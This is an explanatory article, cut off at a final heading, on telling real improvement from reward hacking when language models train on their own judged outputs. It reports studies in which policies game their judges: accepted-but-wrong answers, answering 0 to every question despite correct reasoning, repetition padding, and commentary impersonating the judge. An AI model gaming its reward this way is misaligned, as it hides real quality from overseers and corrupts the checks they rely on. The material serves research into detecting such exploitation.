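# Telling real improvement from proxy exploitation during iterative self-training

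## What is a self-training loop, and what does exploiting the judge mean?

Self-training is a way to improve a language model with text it wrote itself. A developer gives the model a set of problems and samples several answers to each. An automatic judge scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The new model then writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats. Developers like the method because human answers and ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that people struggle to check very long chains of reasoning or work near the limit of expert knowledge.

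Training pushes the judge's scores up whether the answers are getting better or drifting towards ones that the judge overrates. The two cases are hard to tell apart because the loop's own score looks the same in both.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a model is asked how many rolls remain after a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. The correct answer is 22. The model writes four answers, and a judge that is given the problem but no reference solution scores each one between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.575.

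| Answer | Final number | Judge's score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy and correct | 22 | 0.8 | +0.225 |
| Muddled but correct | 22 | 0.5 | −0.075 |
| Tidy, with a slip (6 × 12 = 82) | 32 | 0.9 | +0.325 |
| Breaks off halfway | none | 0.1 | −0.475 |

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, raises the probability of answers that score above their group's average and lowers that of the rest. In this example, it pushes the model hardest towards the tidy wrong answer and slightly away from a correct one. Other methods use the scores differently. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) paired the best and worst of four answers and trained the model to prefer the better-scoring one.

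The policy is the model being trained, which answers prompts. A round is one pass of generating, judging and training. A single bad verdict among thousands does little harm. But if the judge consistently overrates tidy wrong answers, each round trains the policy to write more of them, and the next round starts from that policy.

### Kinds of judge

Yang and colleagues sort judges by where their evidence comes from, which is useful for thinking about how far to trust a score during training.

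In the simplest arrangement, the policy is prompted to grade its own answers. This requires no second model, but the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake may also keep the policy from detecting it. A variant skips the grading prompt and rewards the policy for confidence in its answer.

The judge can instead be a separate model whose weights stay frozen. It can be a general language model or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used frozen language models that read a maths problem and a solution and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout, but the answers it scores move steadily away from those its developers used to build or test it.

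Some developers therefore retrain the judge each round on the policy's latest answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows exploitation, although the gains shrink with each iteration. Retraining also changes how the judge scores, so a 0.8 in round four may not mean the same thing as a 0.8 in round one. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot and driving policies, addresses this by scoring the old and new policies with the same version of the judge.

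A majority vote needs no judge model. The developer samples many answers to a problem, treats the most frequent final answer as correct, and rewards every answer that matches it. If five of eight answers to the baker's problem are 32, the developer uses 32 as the answer key for that round. In the experiments in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting worked only for models already specialised in mathematics.

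Finally, the judge can be an executed test, in which a computer runs a program against test cases or a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a proof. This is the best-grounded kind of judge because its evidence comes from outside the policy's own distribution of answers. It can still miss errors in cases the tests omit.

### Proxy score, held-out reference and gap

The proxy score is the judge's score, which training pushes up. The held-out reference is a measure of real quality that the loop never uses. The judge–reference gap is the proxy score minus the reference, with both measured on the same answers and the same scale.

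The choice of reference depends on the task and the budget. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) compared final answers with a hidden answer key. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because enough human labels would have been too expensive, and trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three frontier models, which it called a stronger reference, not ground truth.

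The table below uses invented numbers for a policy over four rounds.

| Case | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Proxy score | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| | Reference | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | Gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Plateau | Proxy score | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| | Reference | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
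| | Gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exploitation | Proxy score | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| | Reference | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| | Gap | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The gap of 0.10 at the start only means that the judge is lenient, but growth in the gap indicates exploitation. Real and false gains often occur together. In round 1 of the exploitation case, for example, the answers improved by 0.04 while the proxy score rose by 0.08. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this mixture in a medical task where the judge graded answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. They calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

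Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose at first and later fell, as in the invented example. But true performance does not always fall. Zhou trained a policy on its own verdicts about grade-school maths problems, in an answer format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20.

Whether flat accuracy counts as exploitation depends on the definition. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In its example, the owner of a house values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic then earns more reward than one that cleans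 the other two rooms. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy, and optimising the proxy must lead to a lower true reward than that policy earned. They reason that a mediocre result should not count as hacking.

By that standard Zhou's policy barely qualifies, even though its 94% is 74 percentage points too high. The broader definition is more useful for judging a round of self-training. It defines proxy exploitation as a rise in the proxy score that comes from the judge's errors and not from better answers. Many authors call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

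The judge's errors include errors in its instructions. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a strong judge, models that applied the rubric preferred the trained policy, but models that compared the answers without the rubric preferred the policy from before training. The answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. A reference that applies the same rubric as the judge would not detect this decline.

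### What resembles exploitation

A policy can make real gains on the loop's tasks that don't carry over elsewhere. Huang and colleagues retrained driving policies on scenes from three cities and tested them in Boston, which the loop never used. Some policies actually drove better on the loop's scenes but worse in Boston. In one set of runs, even a judge that made no errors on the loop's scenes would have kept 8 of 15 such policies. Huang and colleagues call this a transfer gap, as opposed to judge error. Judge error occurred in their robot-arm experiment, where in one round the classifier that decided whether the arm had succeeded accepted 65 of 196 failures.

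Overfitting is similar to failed transfer, but it shows up even on new problems of the same kind. A policy that has memorised solutions might get 95% of its training problems right but only 60% of new ones from the same textbook. The judge's 95% score is still correct. To distinguish exploitation from overfitting and failed transfer, a developer can apply the reference to the same answers the judge scored. The judge and the reference will disagree on those answers if the policy has exploited the judge, but agree if the problem is overfitting or failed transfer.

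A policy can also stop improving under a perfectly accurate judge, because it is too small or its training is too short. Wang checked for this by repeating the training with the answer key in place of the judge. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters then gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy, so the model judges had caused its earlier failure to gain. A policy with 0.5 billion parameters gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +5.9, so flat accuracy in the small policy is not evidence against the judge. The change in acceptance is better evidence. Under one frozen judge, the accepted share of the small policy's answers to held-out problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25.

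### Exploitation needs no intent

Exploiting the judge doesn't require a schemer, though words like "hacking" suggest one. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean only running a search process that tends towards policies with a higher proxy reward.

Selection alone is enough to favour answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model never changes, so it cannot have learned anything about the judge. Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that as n grows, the gold score of the selected answers first rises and then falls. Zhou also found wrong answers passing the judge under best-of-n selection, in programming and competition maths.

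An answer that exploits the judge can look like an ordinary mistake. One of Wang's problems asks for the total of three people's drawings. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer with a score of 0.82. Training against the judge makes such fluent but wrong solutions more common. The survey by Wang and colleagues also describes models that come to treat the evaluator as something to manipulate. That is a stronger claim, and the definition of exploitation does not depend on it.

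### KL divergence, entropy and pass@k

Three more quantities describe how the policy's answers change, regardless of how the judge scores them. Suppose that before training, the policy answers the baker's problem with 22 half the time and 32 half the time, and after training it answers 32 nine times in ten.

KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the policy at the start. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and then averages over the answers that the new policy gives:

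0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the probabilities haven't changed. If the correct answer had risen to nine in ten instead, the divergence would also be 0.37 nats. Real answers contain many tokens (words or pieces of words), and the divergence accumulates across them, so it often reaches several nats for a whole answer. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for the best of 4 answers and about 10 nats for the best of 60,000. They treat KL divergence as a measure of how much optimisation has been applied, as do Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In a loop with several rounds, the divergence depends on whether one measures it from the original model or from the previous round's model.

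Entropy measures how spread out the policy's answers are. With two equally likely answers, it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It drops to 0.33 if one answer has a 90% chance and the other 10%, and to zero if the policy always gives the same answer. Researchers often compute it over the possible next tokens. It is one of several measures of output diversity, which can also mean variety in wording, solution methods or final answers.

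Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a policy solves a problem one time in five, its pass@1 is 0.20 and its pass@4 is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59. Two policies with the same average pass@1 over a set of problems can have different average pass@4. For example, a policy that solves each of two problems half the time has an average pass@1 of 0.50, and so does a policy that always solves one of them and never the other. The first policy's average pass@4 is 0.94, while the second's is still 0.50.

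Sampling can also mislead in the opposite direction. After fifty training steps, one of Wang's policies was 23 percentage points more accurate on randomly sampled answers. Under greedy decoding, where the policy always takes the most probable next token, the change was 3.5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Training had mostly concentrated the samples on answers that were already the most probable. This also happened when the answer key was the reward, so it is not by itself a sign of exploitation.

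### The candidate signals

The most direct candidates for telling improvement from exploitation are held-out references, which are checks against known answers and human ratings that the loop never trains on. Judge drift is the next most direct. It is a change over rounds in how well the judge's verdicts match real quality on the policy's current answers. Researchers track it using the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and discrimination, which is the acceptance rate on correct answers minus the rate on wrong ones. Both require some answers whose correctness is known. Developers can compute KL divergence and most measures of output diversity without labels, using the policy's own samples and probabilities in every round.

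## Why can the loop's own score not show real improvement?

When a majority vote is the judge, the reward is 1 for an answer that matches the most frequent one and 0 for any other. (Researchers say "majority" even when the leading answer has less than half the votes.) The loop's score is the average reward, which is the share of answers that match the leading one, and the correct answer plays no part in calculating it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this reward intrinsic because it comes entirely from the policy's own outputs. They also derive what happens when a policy trains on it.

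### How each update strengthens the leading answer

Many reinforcement learning methods weigh reward against KL divergence. They look for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model),

where β sets the cost of each nat of divergence. This problem has a well-known solution. The optimal policy gives every answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × e^(reward/β).

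When the reward comes from a majority vote, the second factor is e^(1/β) for answers that match the leading one and 1 for all others. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every matching answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the leading answer had a share p before the update, its new share is

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Equivalently, a full update multiplies the leading answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). He et al. use the updated policy as the reference for the next update, so the multiplication repeats. A real training step covers only part of the distance to the optimum, so e^(1/β) is an upper limit on each step's multiplier.

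Take β = 1, so each full update multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Suppose the leading answer to the baker's problem starts with 40% of the votes, the runner-up starts with 35%, and other answers share the remaining 25%. One of the top two is the correct answer, 22, and the other is 32. The table shows what happens when 22 starts in the lead and when 32 does.

| Full updates | Share of the leading answer (proxy score) | Accuracy if 22 leads | Accuracy if 32 leads |
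|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The proxy score rises from 0.40 to 0.97 whether the policy is learning the right answer or unlearning it. The entropy of the final answers and their KL divergence from the starting model are also the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires knowing the right answer, which is that the baker has 22 rolls left.

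He and colleagues prove that the share of the leading answer converges to 1 if that answer stays the same throughout training and every update raises its share by more than a negligible amount. They call this process sharpening. The remaining distance to 1 shrinks geometrically, by a factor that approaches e^(−1/β) if every update is a full one. The final policy always gives the leading answer, but it can still reach it through different chains of reasoning, in the same proportions as the starting model. Most of their training runs had no KL penalty, so the derivation is better evidence about the direction of training than about its speed.

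### How realistic the assumptions are

To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four maths problems separately and sampled 1,024 answers at every step. The leading answers started with 7% to 15% of the samples. Each kept its lead throughout, and after 50 steps they had 98.5% to 99.8%.

The first assumption is less secure in ordinary training runs, which use far fewer samples, often eight per problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error. The policy's most probable answer may be wrong, in which case more samples only make the vote more likely to pick it. Or the sample may favour an answer that isn't the most probable one. If the policy gives its most probable answer 40% of the time and the runner-up 35%, the runner-up will often win a vote among eight answers, so the label can change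 from one step to the next.

When answers are almost equally likely, chance can influence which one training comes to favor, but that answer still tends to take over. *Co-RL* (2026) proves this tendency for problems with two possible answers. The answer with more than half the probability gains more, while the other loses what it has. An exact tie is unstable. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes training on a fixed set of answers as a race between the leading ones, and gives a way to predict before training which questions have an outcome that is still undecided.

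*JURY-RL* (2026) finds the same tendency in GRPO, the training method from the baker's example. In its standard form, GRPO also divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If five of eight answers agree, those five each get a weight of +0.77 and the other three each get −1.29. If seven agree, the weights are +0.38 and −2.65. GRPO then pushes the single dissenting answer down much harder than it pushes any of the others up, even if the dissenting answer is the only correct one.

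### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran such a loop long enough to see both good and bad results. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using a vote over 32 answers to each problem. For comparison, they trained the same model on the true answers. They tested both versions on competition problems from outside the training sets.

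At first the two versions improved at about the same rate. At its peak, the self-trained model was roughly twice as accurate as the starting model, and on two of the three training sets it essentially matched the best result from training on true answers. On the third set, DAPO, which contains about 17,400 difficult competition problems, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers continued to improve slowly.

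The self-reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped at about the time that accuracy fell. A developer who had only the reward curve would have seen the loop's highest scores just as the model stopped working. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model without the specialised maths training, also collapsed on DAPO, and the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed on an easier dataset after more than two passes through it.

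He and colleagues tested whether better training settings could prevent this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five intrinsic rewards and varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem. Accuracy rose and then fell in nearly every setting, and the settings mainly affected when it fell. With mini-batches of a single problem, majority voting collapsed within 20 steps. Using more answers per problem also made collapse worse, although it gives a more reliable estimate of the policy's most likely answer. Runs with 32 answers per problem collapsed within 180 steps, while those with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the run still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

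Adding a KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. The formula above suggests this was partly because the penalty was too weak. With β = 0.005, e^(1/β) is e^200, so even with the original model as a permanent reference, the optimal policy is almost free to settle on a single answer.

The model mattered more than most settings. The 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 failed by step 40, while a small Qwen model already trained on another model's reasoning stayed stable throughout its run. He et al. propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training on true answers.

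### Three ways to fail

The five rewards did not all fail in the same way. Majority voting and self-certainty (a reward for next-token probabilities that are far from uniform) deteriorated slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data at its best settings.

A third reward, the probability of the whole answer, made the policy's answers too short. This probability is the product of all the token probabilities, so each additional token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. The policy could therefore raise its reward by leaving out the reasoning.

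The other two rewards average confidence over tokens, so shorter answers don't score higher. But repeated text is very predictable, so the policy learned to pad its answers with repetition. Brevity and repetition can each raise measured confidence without making an answer more likely to be correct.

He et al. also trained on single problems to see whether the loop corrects mistakes. They chose 25 problems at random and trained a separate copy of the model on each for 100 passes, rewarding confidence. Under greedy decoding, the model's answer went from wrong to right in only two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more confident without any change in whether its answer was correct.

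The harm seems to come mainly from wrong majorities. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on majority votes with training that masked every wrong vote. Masking stabilised the model's performance. Without it, the votes became steadily less accurate before the sharp decline, as the policy trained on its own wrong answers and then voted for them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with problem difficulty, which may help explain why DAPO is such a hard case.

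Shafayat and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by training on only the easiest third of DAPO, selected either with true answers or by how strongly the starting model's votes agreed. The model did not collapse on either subset during three passes through the data. On the subset selected with true answers, the self-reward climbed quickly to nearly 1 and settled around 0.9, while held-out accuracy remained high. The self-reward was also high on the full set, where the model did collapse. A high self-reward, even early in training, is therefore not a reliable sign of collapse.

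### One answer for every problem

After 1,200 steps on the full DAPO set, the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained no longer attempted the problems and instead produced a few nearly random tokens, then put 1 in the answer box. When they asked how many perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, for example, its whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. The text had become more random while the final answers had become identical, so whether diversity appears to rise or fall depends on which of the two is measured.

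If every sample has the same final answer, the vote is unanimous and the policy gets the maximum reward, whatever the question was. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) also warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every maths problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* later found almost exactly this in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model's performance improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps, and by step 846 it was answering 0 to every question. One problem asked for a sucrose solution of a given concentration made with 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculated that this needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel under a given torque and resistance, and the model's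 reasoning contained the right formula, but its final answer was again 0. Both responses earned the full reward of 1.0.

This example is unusual because the model could still solve the problems. The vote counts only final answers, so it did not reward the model for reporting what it had worked out. Someone who read the reasoning but not the final answers might have concluded that training was going well.

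The sharpening derivation does not fully explain these constant answers. It treats each problem separately and predicts that the policy will settle on each problem's own leading answer. The baker's problem would end at 22 or 32, and a problem about perfect squares would end at a different answer. For the policy to give the same answer everywhere, what it learns on one problem has to affect its answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models this by letting many problems share a parameter, as they do in a neural network, and uses this coupling to explain why collapse depends on dataset size.

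Shafayat and colleagues offer a similar explanation. With a small set of problems, the policy's answers to each problem soon match. They then all earn the same reward, so none differs from the average and the policy stops learning. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the policy's answers still differ. At some point, always giving the same answer becomes an easier way to earn reward than solving them.

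Updating the labels seems to contribute as well. When Shafayat and colleagues took all the labels from the starting model's votes and kept them fixed, training was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. But training can still fail with fixed labels. In an extreme test, He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems once, fixed the rewards, and made 1,024 updates on that single batch. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1.0, while accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. Reusing the same answers may explain the difference, since Shafayat and colleagues' policy kept generating new ones.

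### Real gains from the same reward

Real improvement can accompany a rising self-reward. In both sets of experiments, the early gains appeared on problems outside the training data, scored against true answers. Voting works at first because the most common answer is correct more often than a typical single answer, so training the policy towards it helps on average.

Self-training can also do more than make the policy more consistent. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) without giving it the answers. Before training, a vote over 1,024 samples got 50.8% of the problems right. If training had only made the model settle on the answer it initially gave most often to each problem, accuracy would have stopped there. After training, single answers were correct 68.1% of the time. The test is small, and the 17-point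 difference amounts to about five problems, but the result is hard to reconcile with a loop that only makes the model more consistent on each problem separately.

Training on one problem can evidently help with another. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) followed 66 difficult maths problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as expected from sampling noise. The paper attributes the corrections to training on other problems. Over the same 20 steps, the amount by which the loop's reward overstated its accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, whereas it stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 in a run with true answers.

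In a more extreme test, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority vote was almost always wrong at the start. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers, so the loop was rewarding only errors on these problems, and the self-reward was still converging upwards. Yet the model's accuracy on two separate competition sets improved. In another experiment, they trained on six problems individually, each with a reward that mostly favoured wrong answers, and the model went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set. This second result is weaker evidence because the model had also begun answering those two problems correctly when trained on them directly, so it was probably close to solving them already.

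Training on small datasets also avoided the collapse. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO, from 32 problems to about 16,000. Training remained stable on subsets of 32 and 128 problems, but on subsets of 512 or more the reward consistently rose as correctness fell. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, training again remained stable with 32 and collapsed with 512. With 32 problems the self-reward approached 1, as it does in a collapse, but most of the rewarded answers were correct. They hypothesize that the model overfits to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 nats.

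This makes majority voting more suitable for adapting a model to a small set of unlabelled problems than for long training on a large one. Even then, agreement with the majority is a poor measure of how much the model has improved. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 AIME problems. Majority voting raised its accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, a real improvement. Training on the true answers to the same problems reached 62.7%, which is best read as an upper bound. But the share of answers that agreed with the majority rose much faster under voting than under training on the true answers, and accuracy under voting levelled off soon after that share reached its limit.

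A small number of known answers can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, fewer than 200, and used their known answers to find the training step where accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at the same step.

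## What does a check against known answers reveal?

Known answers can help audit a judge as well as show when to stop training. Zhou measured the gap between a judge's verdicts and the known answers before and after a policy trained on the judge's verdicts.

In each round of the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The same model then judged the answers without seeing a key, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou tested the trained model on 1,319 other problems and compared its pass rate, the share of answers the judge accepted, with its accuracy, the share that matched a key the training loop never used.

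### The arithmetic of the gap

The judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, and the pass rate adds the two together. If a is the policy's accuracy, T the true-positive rate (the share of correct answers that the judge accepts) and F the false-positive rate, then

pass rate = a × T + (1 − a) × F.

Before training, a was 0.209, T was 0.964 and F was 0.651. Out of every 1,000 answers, 209 were correct, and the judge accepted about 201 of them. It also accepted about 515 of the 791 wrong ones, for a total of about 716 and a pass rate of about 0.72. The pass rate was therefore 51 percentage points higher than the actual accuracy before the policy had trained on any of the judge's verdicts.

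The later rise to 0.94, an average over three runs with different random seeds, came almost entirely from wrong answers, since accuracy stayed near 0.20. In the mildest run, the true-positive rate hardly changed, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.651 to 0.906. Discrimination, the difference between the two rates, fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so the verdicts barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

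Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the judge–reference gap:

gap = (1 − a) × F − a × (1 − T).

The gap reaches its maximum of 1 − a when the judge accepts everything, so that F and T are both 1. For a policy with accuracy a = 0.209, the maximum is 0.791, and Zhou's average gap was close to that at 0.735.

Zhou calls this bound falsifiable. If it is calculated from the policy's current accuracy, it always holds, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1. It can fail only if it is calculated from the accuracy before training, since it then assumes that training does not make the policy worse. It does fail in some of Wang's runs, so the starting accuracy is not a safe guide to the worst case. One policy started with an accuracy of 0.33, which would limit the gap to 0.67. After training against a judge with 1 billion parameters, its accuracy was 0.02 and the judge accepted practically all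 its answers, so the gap was about 0.98.

To test whether the judge's reward had caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training with the same data and algorithm but used the answer key to decide which answers to prefer. The gap then moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03. With the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. This rules out the training algorithm as the cause. But accuracy rose only slightly even with the answer key, so, as with Wang's smaller policy, flat accuracy is weak evidence against the judge.

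The outcome also depends on chance. Zhou ran the loop five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 in three runs and did not rise in the other two, while accuracy stayed about the same in all five. A single run in which the pass rate does not rise is therefore poor evidence that a loop is safe.

### What changes when the policy can reason

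An accuracy of 20% is very low for Qwen3-4B on these problems. Zhou deliberately lowered it by switching off the model's thinking mode and requiring a short structured reply, so that there would be plenty of wrong answers for the judge to accept. The same model got 93% of the problems right when it solved them as the judge. The gap of 74 percentage points was measured on this weakened policy, and Zhou's other settings produced much smaller gaps.

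| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, reasoning suppressed (4 billion parameters) | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| The same, 128 problems (8 billion parameters) | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Related maths problems, with reasoning (4 billion parameters) | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
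| TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions (4 billion parameters) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

With reasoning switched on, the gap was only 0.086, mainly because the policy made few mistakes. The judge still accepted 54% of them. A developer who saw only the gap might trust this judge on harder problems, where it would have many more wrong answers to accept. Zhou's risk score, which ranks settings before training, therefore multiplies the false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, the gap was negative because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

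Exploitation can return on harder problems even when the policy reasons freely. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on AIME-like problems. The judge was a smaller frozen model that could solve about two-thirds of the problems. Accuracy on held-out problems rose to 72.6%, then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. When the answer key supplied the reward instead, accuracy reached 77.3%.

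A reader would notice that the policy had learned to insert commentary impersonating the judge, which appeared in almost all its answers by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. But Kenton and colleagues could locate the accuracy peak only because they had the correct answers.

They reduced the problem by training the policy to criticise solutions as well as write them, and showing the judge each criticism before it ruled. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and held up much better as training continued. But they had to limit the criticisms to 150 words because longer ones swayed the judge too easily.

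Known answers can also confirm that self-judged training works. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used a fixed copy of Qwen 2.5 7B to judge a policy that started from the same model. The task was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with (7 × 3) − 2. Checking such an expression is much easier than finding it.

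Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge and compared its verdicts with those of a program that checks the arithmetic. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every prompt. The policy later learned to exploit the three less explicit prompts, and the judge's reward diverged from the true score. Under the most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20%, the same as when the program supplied the reward. Whether the loop worked thus depended on the prompt's wording, but an early check would not have shown which wording to choose.

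### Why a second judge is not enough

A developer without an answer key might ask other models to confirm the judge's verdicts. Zhou tested this by giving the trained policy's answers to three judges that had played no part in its training. All three accepted a larger share of the policy's wrong answers after training than before. The share rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of the policy.

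A panel that required a unanimous verdict from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges still accepted 55% of wrong answers in the mildest of three runs, and 65% on average. If the judges had erred independently in the mildest run, all three would have accepted 47%. Most of the panel's failure came from the judges' individual error rates, and the overlap in their errors added another 8 percentage points. Training directly against the panel raised its false-positive rate from 41% to 73%, and that of a fourth judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%.

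Judges share errors even when no policy has trained against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

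effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation. For nine judges the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong.

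Judges' mistakes do not necessarily become more independent as the judges become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Their majority was still right on 93% of the pairs, so such a panel can be useful, but its agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges would be.

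Wrong answers that fool one judge do not always fool another. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges and showed them to a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. The Llama judge found the answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly more persuasive than the policy's original mistakes, but answers that had fooled the stronger Qwen judges kept some of their persuasive effect. A judge from another family can therefore expose some exploitation when it disagrees, but its agreement does not show that the gains are real.

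### A judge that answers first

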